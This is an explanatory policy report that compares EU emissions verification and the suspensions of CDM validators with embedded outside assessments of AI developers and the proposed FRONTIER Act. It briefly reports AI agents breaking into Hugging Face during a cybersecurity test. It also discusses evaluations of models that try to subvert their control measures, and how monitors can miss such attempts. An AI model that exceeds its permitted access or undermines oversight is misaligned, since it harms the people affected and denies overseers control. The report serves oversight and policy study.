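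The verifier checks the operator's meters and calculations, and leaves any corrections to the emissions report to the operator. It doesn't measure the plant's emissions again with a second gas meter or replace the approved method with one it prefers. A verified figure can therefore still be wrong if the approved method is biased, as some of the flow measurements at American coal plants appear to have been.

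### When errors become material

Article 23 sets the materiality level at 5% of reported emissions for category A and B plants and 2% for category C plants, which are the largest.

A large coal plant that reports 2 million tonnes of emissions has a materiality level of 40,000 tonnes, worth about €3.1 million at the July 2026 allowance price. If the verifier finds that the report omits coal deliveries accounting for another 46,000 tonnes of emissions, or 2.3%, it can't give a satisfactory opinion until the operator corrects the report. At the gas-fired power station, which is in category B, a 2.3% error would not normally be material.

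Several small errors can add up to a material one, however. Suppose the station reports 268,800 tonnes, so that its materiality level is 13,440 tonnes, and the verifier finds these errors:

| Error | Missing emissions | Share of reported total |
|---|---|---|
| The operator left 2,000 tonnes of gas out of its spreadsheet | 5,376 tonnes | 2.0% |
| It used an energy content of 48.0 gigajoules a tonne instead of 48.7 | 3,920 tonnes | 1.5% |
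| It forgot a backup boiler with its own gas supply | 4,500 tonnes | 1.7% |
| Total | 13,796 tonnes | 5.1% |

If the operator corrected only the boiler's emissions, the two remaining errors would total 9,296 tonnes, or 3.5%. This is below the 5% threshold, so the verifier could list them and still give a satisfactory opinion. Operators must still correct every error the verifier reports, and these two would be worth about €730,000 in allowances.

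The verifier can also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or the circumstances. It might do so if the operator had deliberately hidden the boiler.

### Assessors inside AI developers

Outside evaluators have usually tested AI models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving them early versions of its models, beginning with GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some of the worst problems. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The risk also depends on how a developer monitors and controls its models internally, which outsiders can't learn from the model alone.

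An embedded assessment places outside assessors within the developer, with access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic promised such assessors the access an employee would have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the measures meant to keep them under control.
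- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run and the agreed access, it sets its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
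- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help to fix problems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than a verifier's.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, identifies seven questions that such agreements must settle. The table applies them to a European verifier and to the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

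| Question | European verifier | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole emissions report, and whether the operator followed its plan | The quality and coverage of selected tests |
| Information gathering | All relevant information, including the site | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Duration | Set by the verifier, with extra time if needed | Six weeks |
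| Timing | Every year, before the authority's deadline | From early December 2026, with a follow-up intended in early 2027 |
| Terms of engagement | The operator pays a licensed firm | OpenAI pays no fee, covers computing costs and approves the staff |
| Disclosure | Full verification report to the authority | Public report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Escalation | Refusal of a satisfactory opinion | Appeal to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

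GovAI recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. Both would cover how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue their developers' intended goals. OpenAI's pilots cover parts of this for limited periods.

### What assessors can see and publish

Apollo's team can examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

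Access to staff is more restricted. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. A European verifier conducts interviews too, but the regulation doesn't let the operator choose whom it speaks to. An operator or developer that chose the interviewees could keep a verifier away from the employee who knows what went wrong.

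Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

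Some redaction is reasonable, since a public report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The European system handles confidentiality by giving the authority access to the verifier's full file. Transluce's unredacted findings go instead to the OpenAI Foundation's committee, which oversees OpenAI from within its corporate structure.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Emissions trading operators get a similar chance to correct their figures. Correcting an emissions figure fully resolves the error, but an AI safety failure may already have caused harm and may point to others like it. An assessor should therefore report serious problems even after the developer has fixed them.

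### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics responded quickly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

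OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, so they may not be impartial. But Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a large omission by the standards of emissions trading, where every verifier must check whether the operator followed its plan. OpenAI's September principles included such a check, which makes its absence from the first phase harder to justify.

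Time is another difficulty. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The investigators acknowledged having so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. In European verification terms, this raised the detection risk. A verifier in that position would have to allow more time or state that its scope had been too limited.

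Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. As of early October 2026, Anthropic planned to pay for the work directly and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic promised access to training, staff and information about how it builds and uses its models, but acknowledged that standards for access and reporting were not yet settled.

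Other leading developers promised outside audits in a White House accord in September. But Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November that much of the testing was still internal. Google DeepMind, for example, combines automated tests with specialist teams that try to get around its models' safeguards.

### Checking one claim at a time

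A European verifier starts with a specific claim, the emissions total. An AI assessor also needs a specific claim, because nobody can verify a general statement that a model is safe. OpenAI's September document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that can be tested against evidence, with its conditions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

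Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' claims one by one. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation sets out four that it thinks a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that control it or its successors:

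1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests found no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The developer would detect reasoning that pointed towards it.

The OpenAI pilot covers all four claims. They are much clearer than a general promise of safety, but the third is very hard to verify. Suppose the company's models produce a million transcripts, and an assessor reads a random sample of 3,000 and finds no attempt at subversion. The assessor can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows for up to 1,000 attempts. A single attempt would disprove the claim, whereas an emissions error confined to 0.1% of the data would rarely be material.

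The assessor can improve its chances of finding an attempt by searching where one is most likely, such as among transcripts that the company's monitors have flagged. But if the monitors miss the same attempts as the assessor, the claim will look stronger than it is.

An assessor's access and time limit how confident it can be. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits at the lowest to continuous verification at the highest, and in January 2026 they placed the best practice of the time at the lowest level. OpenAI's pilots give outsiders more access than they usually had then, but are still limited in time, and the assessors depend on OpenAI for much of their evidence. European verifiers, by contrast, must all reach the same level, reasonable assurance, or say that they could not.

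A verifier's opinion that the scope of verification was too limited would be especially useful for AI. Apollo similarly plans to list the questions it could not assess. But an operator that receives this opinion can't transfer its allowances, while OpenAI faces no automatic consequence if Apollo's list is long. If an AI regulator applied a conservative default to every unassessed claim, developers would have a reason to give evaluators the access they lacked.

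### A materiality level for a capability threshold

In the hypothetical cyber evaluation from earlier sections, a model is tested on 20 practice networks, and a score of six triggers stronger safeguards. A materiality level of 5% would make little sense here. In emissions trading, every tonne of carbon dioxide costs an operator the same, so a larger error always matters more. In the evaluation, correcting a score from one to four wouldn't affect the safeguards required, but correcting it from five to six would mean the developer needs stronger ones.

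An error could instead count as material if it might move the score across the threshold, either alone or combined with other errors. Suppose the developer reports a score of four and an assessor finds two problems in the logs. On one network, the model retrieved the hidden file, but the scoring software did not recognise it. On another, a hacking tool crashed in all 10 attempts, so the test did not show whether the model could break in.

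The first correction raises the score to five. If the test plan counts a faulty network as broken into, the second raises it to six. The two problems are material only in combination. The developer would have to either repair the tool and repeat the test on that network, or adopt the stronger safeguards.

This definition would also help the assessor decide how much to check. If the developer reports a score of one, it would take five missed successes to reach the threshold, so a sample of the logs may be enough. If the developer reports a score of five, the assessor should examine every failed attempt on the other 15 networks.

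Even with perfect records, the score could be one too low, because a model's success varies from attempt to attempt. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a particular network on each attempt, it will fail all 10 attempts about 35% of the time (0.9^10). European verifiers don't count permitted measurement uncertainty as an error, but near a capability threshold the same kind of uncertainty can determine whether the developer needs stronger safeguards. The test plan could therefore require 30 more attempts on each unbroken network whenever the score is five. That would cut the chance of missing the network in this example to about 1.5%.

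## Accrediting verifiers and keeping them impartial

A verifier that finds a material error may have to refuse a satisfactory opinion to the company that pays its fee. The EU tries to protect the verifier's judgement by forbidding most other ties between the two companies and having a national accreditation body inspect every verifier each year. AI assessors have no comparable system, though a bill in the US Congress would license some of them. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published minimum conditions for assessors' work.

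### Ties that disqualify a verifier

Article 43 of the European Commission's verification regulation bars a verifier from being an operator, owning one or belonging to one. A verifier can't share managers, staff or finances with the operator it checks. It must also be independent of the bodies that trade allowances, which could profit from knowing a plant's emissions early.

The article also keeps verifiers from checking their own work. If the gas-fired power station from earlier sections hires an engineering firm to write its monitoring plan or help maintain its monitoring system, no part of that firm can verify the station's emissions report. Ties to a separate consultancy that did this work, such as common owners or commissions for client referrals, can also disqualify a verifier. Otherwise a verifier could sell the advice through a sister company. The verifier can still recommend improvements,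 but the operator has to design them or hire someone else to do it.

Individual staff must also be free of conflicts. The *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (European co-operation for Accreditation, 2022), which binds the national accreditation bodies, treats employing someone known to have advised the client as a high threat to a verifier's impartiality. If the advice had nothing to do with the emissions figures, the verifier may still be able to take the job, but it must assess the risk, put controls in place and document its reasons for that particular client.

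Article 43 does not expressly forbid a fee that depends on the verifier's opinion. Such a fee would be hard to reconcile with the general duty of impartiality, but a version of the article for AI would be better with an explicit ban.

### Rotating the person but not the firm

The lead auditor, who directs the verification team, can verify the same plant for five consecutive years and must then take a three-year break from it. A lead auditor who verifies the power station's reports for 2026 to 2030 can't return until the 2034 report. For aircraft operators, the limit is six annual verifications, followed by the same break. The count for plants seems to restart if the auditor skips a year, since the rule refers to consecutive years.

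A verification firm can keep the same client indefinitely. Each time it returns to an operator, it must consider the risk to its impartiality and take measures to reduce it, but Article 43 doesn't specify any measures. The article also doesn't limit how much of a verifier's income can come from one client. If a small verifier earns €300,000 a year, including €90,000 from one company's ten plants, changing the lead auditor at each plant doesn't reduce the firm's interest in keeping that company's business.

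The rules leave the largest conflict of interest in place, because the operator still selects and pays the verifier. An operator that dislikes a harsh opinion can hire another licensed firm the following year, although the new firm will receive the previous verification report.

### Getting and keeping a licence

A European verifier is licensed only for the kinds of plant for which it has shown competence. The gas-fired power station falls into the simplest group, which covers plants that burn standard commercial fuels and small and medium-sized plants that burn natural gas. A verifier licensed only for that group can't verify an oil refinery or an aluminium smelter.

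Every auditor must know the emissions rules, auditing methods and the technical side of monitoring in the sector. A qualified evaluator within the firm watches new auditors at work before the firm treats them as competent. According to European co-operation for Accreditation, verifiers must review their staff's performance every year and observe them on site at least every three years, because experience and training alone do not prove competence.

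Before granting a licence, the accreditation body sends assessors to visit the verifier's offices, read a sample of its files and accompany its staff on a verification, a practice called witnessing. Staff may be more careful than usual when an assessor is present, so it is useful that the files include jobs no assessor observed.

A licence lasts for up to five years. The accreditation body repeats the office visit and the witnessing within 12 months of granting the licence and every year after that. It carries out a full reassessment before the licence expires, and it can inspect a verifier at any time.

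The accreditation body must suspend or narrow a licence after a serious breach or repeated failures. It must withdraw the licence if the verifier doesn't fix the problem, if the verifier deliberately gave false information or concealed something, or if a court finds one of the verifier's senior managers or verification staff guilty of fraud. The sanction takes effect as soon as the body notifies the verifier, and the verifier can appeal.

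### How accreditation bodies and regulators share what they know

Regulators often learn things about verifiers that accreditation bodies don't. Suppose the competent authority inspects the power station and finds a backup boiler that the verifier missed. The authority must report such findings to the accreditation body every year. If the findings show that the verifier broke the rules, the accreditation body must treat them as a complaint and tell the authority within three months what it has done.

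Each verifier tells its accreditation body by 15 November which plants it will check, when, and with which staff. The accreditation body sends the regulators its inspection programme by 31 December and, by 1 June, a summary of its inspections, the complaints it received and what it did about them. When a verifier works abroad, its accreditation body can ask that country's accreditation body to observe the verifier.

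Accreditation bodies need supervision too. They can't offer verification or consultancy, own shares in verifiers or take on part of the competent authority's role. They must also undergo regular peer evaluations of their work, organised by European co-operation for Accreditation, and the results are public. Member states must accept licences from any body that has passed its evaluation. This stops countries from shutting out foreign verifiers, but it also means a lenient accreditation body could affect plants across the EU.

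It is harder to find out how often accreditation bodies impose sanctions than what the sanctions are. Each body must keep a public database of the verifiers it has licensed, including any sanctions. The regulation allows these databases to be merged but doesn't require that or a published total. A single list of suspensions, with reasons, would be an inexpensive improvement, and an AI regulator could keep one from the start. The list would help show whether verifiers are at real risk of losing their licences, as they were under the Clean Development Mechanism, which suspended several of them.

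### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would have two kinds of outsider assess an AI developer. One would audit whether the developer followed its safety framework. The other, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough.

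In the hypothetical cyber evaluation, the compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran the test as its framework required and added stronger safeguards if the score reached six. The licensed verifier would assess whether six is a sensible threshold and whether the safeguards would work.

The yearly compliance audit would apply to companies that develop models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor would need proven competence but no licence. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read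 documents on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. This direct reporting is stronger than the European procedure, in which the operator passes the verifier's report to the authority.

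The licensed verifier also has to answer a much harder question than a European verifier does. The bill counts mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A European verifier never has to decide whether a power station's electricity is worth its emissions. Judging whether a framework is adequate is closer to approving a monitoring plan, which the competent authority does in Europe.

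### Winning and losing an American licence

The US House of Representatives bill would give the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the licensing rules. Applicants would submit a plan covering their test methods, how they would keep those methods up to date, their subcontractors and their staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest.

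The grounds for revoking a licence include a misleading plan, lost independence and obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

European accreditation bodies judge verifiers mainly on competence and procedure, so this link to results is new. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of licensing, welcomes it as a way to let verifiers improve their methods while holding them accountable for results in practice. The rule gives verifiers a strong reason to look for weaknesses. It might also lead a cautious verifier to recommend every safeguard it can think of, to protect itself if something goes wrong.

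Judging verifiers by results alone would be a slow way to find bad ones, because catastrophes are rare. A verifier could do careless work for years before anything exposed it. Observed assessments and yearly inspections would catch some of this earlier. The bill does not list them among the topics for the licensing rules, but the Under Secretary could add them.

Verifiers would also prescribe corrective action and then assess whether the developer had carried it out. The American rules will need a limit like the one in Article 43, which stops verifiers from designing any part of the system they check. A verifier that had designed a developer's safeguards in detail might be reluctant to report later that they didn't work.

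### Where the bill stands

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July. OpenAI supports it, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, its main Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

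Then the Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the main Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes by 1 December. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

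Bills that haven't become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trahan would probably have to reintroduce hers. Democrats will then run the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the bill now sits. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) expects Frank Pallone to chair it. The licensing rules could therefore change considerably.

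California legislators had already proposed two measures in 2025. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to identify, but enrolment alone is little evidence of competence, which is why European accreditation bodies watch verifiers work. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan's version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a demanding California scheme might remain in force.

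### The conditions evaluators want

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) applies to assessors who work inside AI companies. Its signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and several people who run or work for evaluation organisations and so have an interest in the terms.

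They want evaluators to have no owners or governors from the AI companies they assess, no other significant business with those companies, and no payment that depends on the findings. They also want several organisations to evaluate each company, with the same access as its most privileged employees and freedom to publish after a time-limited redaction process. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will continue even if they reach such conclusions.

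The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of such terms. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were early adopters. The signatories want conditions like these codified and enforced. Evaluators currently hold no licence that could be revoked for breaking them.

The table compares the European rules with the two American roles and the letter.

| Question | EU verifier | Compliance auditor in the bill | Licensed verifier in the bill | Forum's letter |
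|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants a licence? | National accreditation body | Nobody | Commerce Department | Nobody |
| Independent of whom? | The operator, the regulator and allowance traders | The developer, financially | The AI industry | The companies it assesses |
| Can it advise the client? | Not on monitoring or reporting | No specific rule | Depends on Commerce's conflict rules | No other significant business |
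| Can its fee depend on the result? | No express ban | No | Depends on Commerce's conflict rules | No |
| Is there rotation? | Lead auditor, after five years | No | Commerce could require it | No, but several organisations at once |

The letter is stricter than Article 43 about other business between a verifier and the company it checks. A European verifier could sell the power station an unrelated service if this didn't threaten its impartiality. Under the letter, a consulting firm such as Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, would have to show that it had no other significant business with the developer. Goodfire is helping OpenAI fix problems in training, so under the European rules it couldn't also verify that the fixes worked.

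The protection against retaliation has no direct European equivalent, and it addresses the weakness that Article 43 does not fix. If an evaluator keeps its funding whatever it finds, the developer can't punish it by hiring a rival. But the letter doesn't settle who should provide the money.

Rotation would need a shorter interval for AI. A European lead auditor verifies five reports before the break, while a licensed AI verifier reporting every six months would reach that number in two and a half years. Assessors who work inside a developer also get to know its staff much better than a verifier who visits a power station gets to know the staff there. Rotation needn't require more people, because lead assessors at different developers could trade places, though each would have to learn a new company's systems.

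### Whether there are enough evaluators

Strict independence could leave too few people to do the work. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns that if only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would effectively ban new models. The figures are hypothetical, but the concern is reasonable because many of the people who know how to test the most capable models learned to do so at the companies that build them.

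Several of the bill's provisions would help with a shortage of verifiers. Very large developers would not need a licensed verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one able to take on a client. Few companies are large enough to be covered. Verifiers could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same conflict rules. According to amuse on X, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, would review the market each year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk also mentions the review of capacity. The review could reveal a shortage but would not train more verifiers.

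A more useful remedy would be to define independence as Europe does. Article 43 concerns a verifier's ties to the operator it is checking, not to the power industry as a whole, while the American bill demands independence from "the artificial intelligence industry". Imagine that there are 60 qualified evaluators and five developers, and that nine of the evaluators used to work for each developer:

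evaluators with no past employment in the industry = 60 − (5 × 9) = 15

evaluators who never worked for a given developer = 60 − 9 = 51

If the Under Secretary excluded everyone who had ever worked in the industry, the five developers would have to share 15 evaluators. If the rule excluded only people who had worked for the developer being evaluated, each developer could draw on 51, though they would still compete for many of the same people.

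The drawback of the narrower rule is that someone who used to work for one developer might own its shares or hope to return, and could therefore favour it by being too hard on a competitor. Former employees may also share the industry's general view of which risks are acceptable, which matters more when the verifier is judging whether a framework is adequate than when it is counting broken networks. A sensible compromise would let former employees work on compliance audits of other developers once they had sold their shares, and apply a stricter rule to whoever signs the judgement on adequacy.

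The newsletter also reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, would rather have the government review the most advanced models itself. The verifier would then no longer depend on its client, but the government would need to hire from the same small group of experts. The Forum's letter would further increase demand for these experts, since it calls for several organisations at each company. If five developers each admitted four organisations, as OpenAI has agreed to do, they would need 20 teams.

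Europe eases shortages by letting a small country rely on another member state's accreditation body, and by letting a verifier bring in a technical expert who works under the lead auditor's direction. Both ideas would suit AI evaluation. A specialist in biological weapons, for instance, could judge one set of tests without qualifying as an auditor. If a regulator required no assessments until there were enough fully independent evaluators, developers would judge themselves in the meantime. It might do better to license teams with minor, published conflicts of interest at first and tighten the rules as more people qualify.

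## Suspensions of carbon offset validators under the Clean Development Mechanism

Between November 2008 and March 2010, the board that ran the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) suspended the three largest firms that checked its offset projects, and partly suspended a fourth. Each resumed full work within 18 weeks, after changing how it chose staff and reviewed their work. Project developers continued to choose and pay the firms.

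### How the scheme worked

The CDM lets developers of projects in developing countries earn offset credits and sell them abroad. By October 2009, it had registered 1,860 projects in 58 countries and issued more than 335 million credits, 115 million of them in the previous year, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2009). The scheme still exists, but on a much smaller scale. The UN's climate change secretariat (UNFCCC, 2025) counts about 6 million credits in its latest reporting period.

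A developer hired an accredited firm to validate the project's design, including its additionality (whether it depended on income from credits). Once the project was running, the developer hired a firm to verify its emission reductions. Officially, these firms are "designated operational entities", but most people call them validators or verifiers.

The ten-member Executive Board could overrule validators. After a validator approved a project, any three Board members or a country involved in the project had eight weeks to request a review, or four weeks for a small project. If nobody requested a review, the Board registered the project automatically.

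The Board also licensed the validators, with advice from an Accreditation Panel that sent teams to inspect them. Europe divides these jobs between two bodies, but the CDM Board could find a problem in a project and order a spot-check of its validator at the same meeting.

The table shows the four suspensions. The return dates for DNV and SGS come from *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (Schneider and Mohr 2010), a report by the German research institute Öko-Institut for the conservation group WWF.

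| Firm | Suspended | Reinstated | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 28 November 2008 | 13 February 2009 | 11 weeks |
| SGS United Kingdom | 11 September 2009 | 4 December 2009 | 12 weeks |
| TÜV SÜD | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks |
| Korea Energy Management Corporation, in 12 of 15 sectors | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks |

### DNV

The Norwegian firm DNV had validated close to half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009). The Board ordered a spot-check of the firm in October 2008 and decided at the same meeting to publish the names of firms it checked from then on. In its published findings, the Board did not explain why it chose DNV. Schneider and Mohr explain that the Board at the time ordered spot-checks case by case, when a project review had revealed major problems.

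The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* (2008) lists five breaches of the accreditation rules that inspectors found when they visited DNV's Oslo office in early November. DNV had assigned experts by broad sector without working out what expertise each technical area within the sector required. It had not followed its internal audit plan and could not show that it had acted on problems the audits found.

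The inspectors also sampled five projects and found no written evidence that the sector experts named on the teams had contributed to the validations. For one project, DNV had no evidence of the technical review that was supposed to precede approval. In another case, the person who approved the work was not qualified to do so.

None of these findings showed that a particular project should have been rejected. DNV questioned whether the rule on technical areas was clear and said its procedures did not require it to document some of the missing steps, but the Board still suspended it. DNV's chief executive, Henrik Madsen, called the suspension "a strong reaction", according to River Resource Hub's *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*.

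The suspension was partial. Under the CDM Executive Board's *Forty-fourth meeting Report* (2008), DNV could continue checking projects under existing contracts and answer questions about requests it had already filed. It could not file new requests to register projects or issue credits, or publish project documents for the public comment stage of validation. The Board gave it six months to correct the faults, after which inspectors would return to check.

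When the Board lifted the suspension in February 2009, it ordered another visit within three months, partly to check that DNV had re-examined all its CDM projects in response to the finding on technical expertise. The Accreditation Panel would also monitor five projects chosen at random. The Board closed the case a year later.

The Japan Consulting Institute, which faced a hearing at the same meeting as DNV, avoided suspension. It brought detailed evidence that it had already corrected its faults, and the Board sent inspectors to confirm this.

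### SGS

The case against SGS began in July 2009, when the Board was considering a request to depart from the approved rules for one project. Information in the request appeared to conflict with two earlier requests for credits and an earlier request to change the project's monitoring plan. The Board did not think the inconsistency had affected the number of credits issued, but it doubted the quality of SGS's verification and ordered a spot-check.

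Inspectors found six breaches at SGS's office in Camberley, England, according to the CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of non-conformities and identified corrective actions* (2009). SGS's internal reviewers had missed an inconsistency in one draft report and were failing to notice gaps in others. For two projects, SGS could not show that anyone had independently reviewed its requests to revise the monitoring plans. It had approved people as technical experts mainly because they had taken part in earlier audits, although the rules required working experience in the field.

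SGS promised to reassess all its staff, require experts to have experience outside auditing, rewrite its review procedure and appraise reviewers regularly. It told the Board it would finish by the end of October. The Board suspended SGS in September because nobody had yet checked the changes. The terms were much the same as DNV's, again with six months to correct the faults. In May 2010 the Board confirmed SGS's licence and closed the follow-up.

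The CDM Executive Board had re-accredited SGS, DNV and TÜV SÜD for three years in all 15 sectors only six months before the suspension, according to its *Forty-sixth meeting* report. All three had passed on-site assessments. An inspector should have been able to see from SGS's files that it hadn't defined the technical areas in some sectors. However, the Board adopted a new accreditation standard in 2009, so the later inspectors may have applied stricter rules.

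### TÜV SÜD and the Korea Energy Management Corporation

The finding against the German firm TÜV SÜD was more serious. Inspectors checking whether it had made earlier corrections noticed that it had withdrawn several projects. They investigated and concluded that the firm had given some of these projects positive opinions despite concerns about their additionality. According to the CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the suspension*, this cast doubt on the firm's ability to give a sound opinion free from "undue pressure".

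The Board did not name the projects or say who might have applied the pressure. The developers who paid TÜV SÜD had an obvious motive, but the pressure could also have come from elsewhere, such as from managers trying to keep to a schedule. The Board also objected that the firm let people qualify as experts in a technical area after three months' work in it.

TÜV SÜD appealed its suspension, but an appeal panel found its complaints unsubstantiated. The firm had six months to investigate the root cause of its problems and correct them, or it would lose its licence. During the suspension, the campaign group CDM Watch complained that TÜV SÜD had published documents for the Plantar project for public comment, which the terms of the suspension forbade (Carbon Market Watch, *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension*).

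The CDM Executive Board refused the Korea Energy Management Corporation (KEMCO) when it applied to renew its licence. The Board's *Korea Energy Management Corporation Modalities of the suspension* gives two grounds. KEMCO had not built the scheme's validation manual into its own procedures despite many opportunities, and it could qualify staff on the basis of energy auditing alone. Its existing licence ran until March 2012, so the Board suspended KEMCO in 12 sectors and let it continue in three, including energy industries and energy demand.

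KEMCO failed another assessment in May 2010, but the CDM Executive Board reinstated both KEMCO and TÜV SÜD in July (*Fifty-fifth meeting Report*, 2010). The Board ordered a follow-up assessment of TÜV SÜD within three months, and the panel planned three more assessments of KEMCO. At the same meeting, the Board ordered a new spot-check of DNV, less than six months after closing the previous one.

### Grading validators by the Board's decisions

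Öko-Institut and WWF graded the validators in 2009 and 2010 by what happened to the projects they had approved. Their *Rating for Designated Operational Entities Accredited under the Clean Development Mechanism* (2009) scored a project 1 if the Board registered it automatically, −1 if the Board rejected it, and between 0 and 0.9 if it needed a review or corrections before registration. A validator's grade depended on its projects' average score.

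Suppose the Board registered 35% of a firm's projects automatically, 40% after corrections (0.6 each) and 15% after both a review and corrections (0.3 each), and rejected 10%:

score = 0.35 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.3 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.535

This firm would get an E, which covered scores from 0.50 to 0.61. An A required at least 0.94.

The 2010 rating drew on 915 projects from 19 firms. Developers had sought registration for these projects between April 2008 and March 2010. Only five firms had at least 40 completed projects, the minimum for a grade.

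| Firm | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV Nord | D | D |
| TÜV SÜD | D | E+ |
| SGS | E | E+ |
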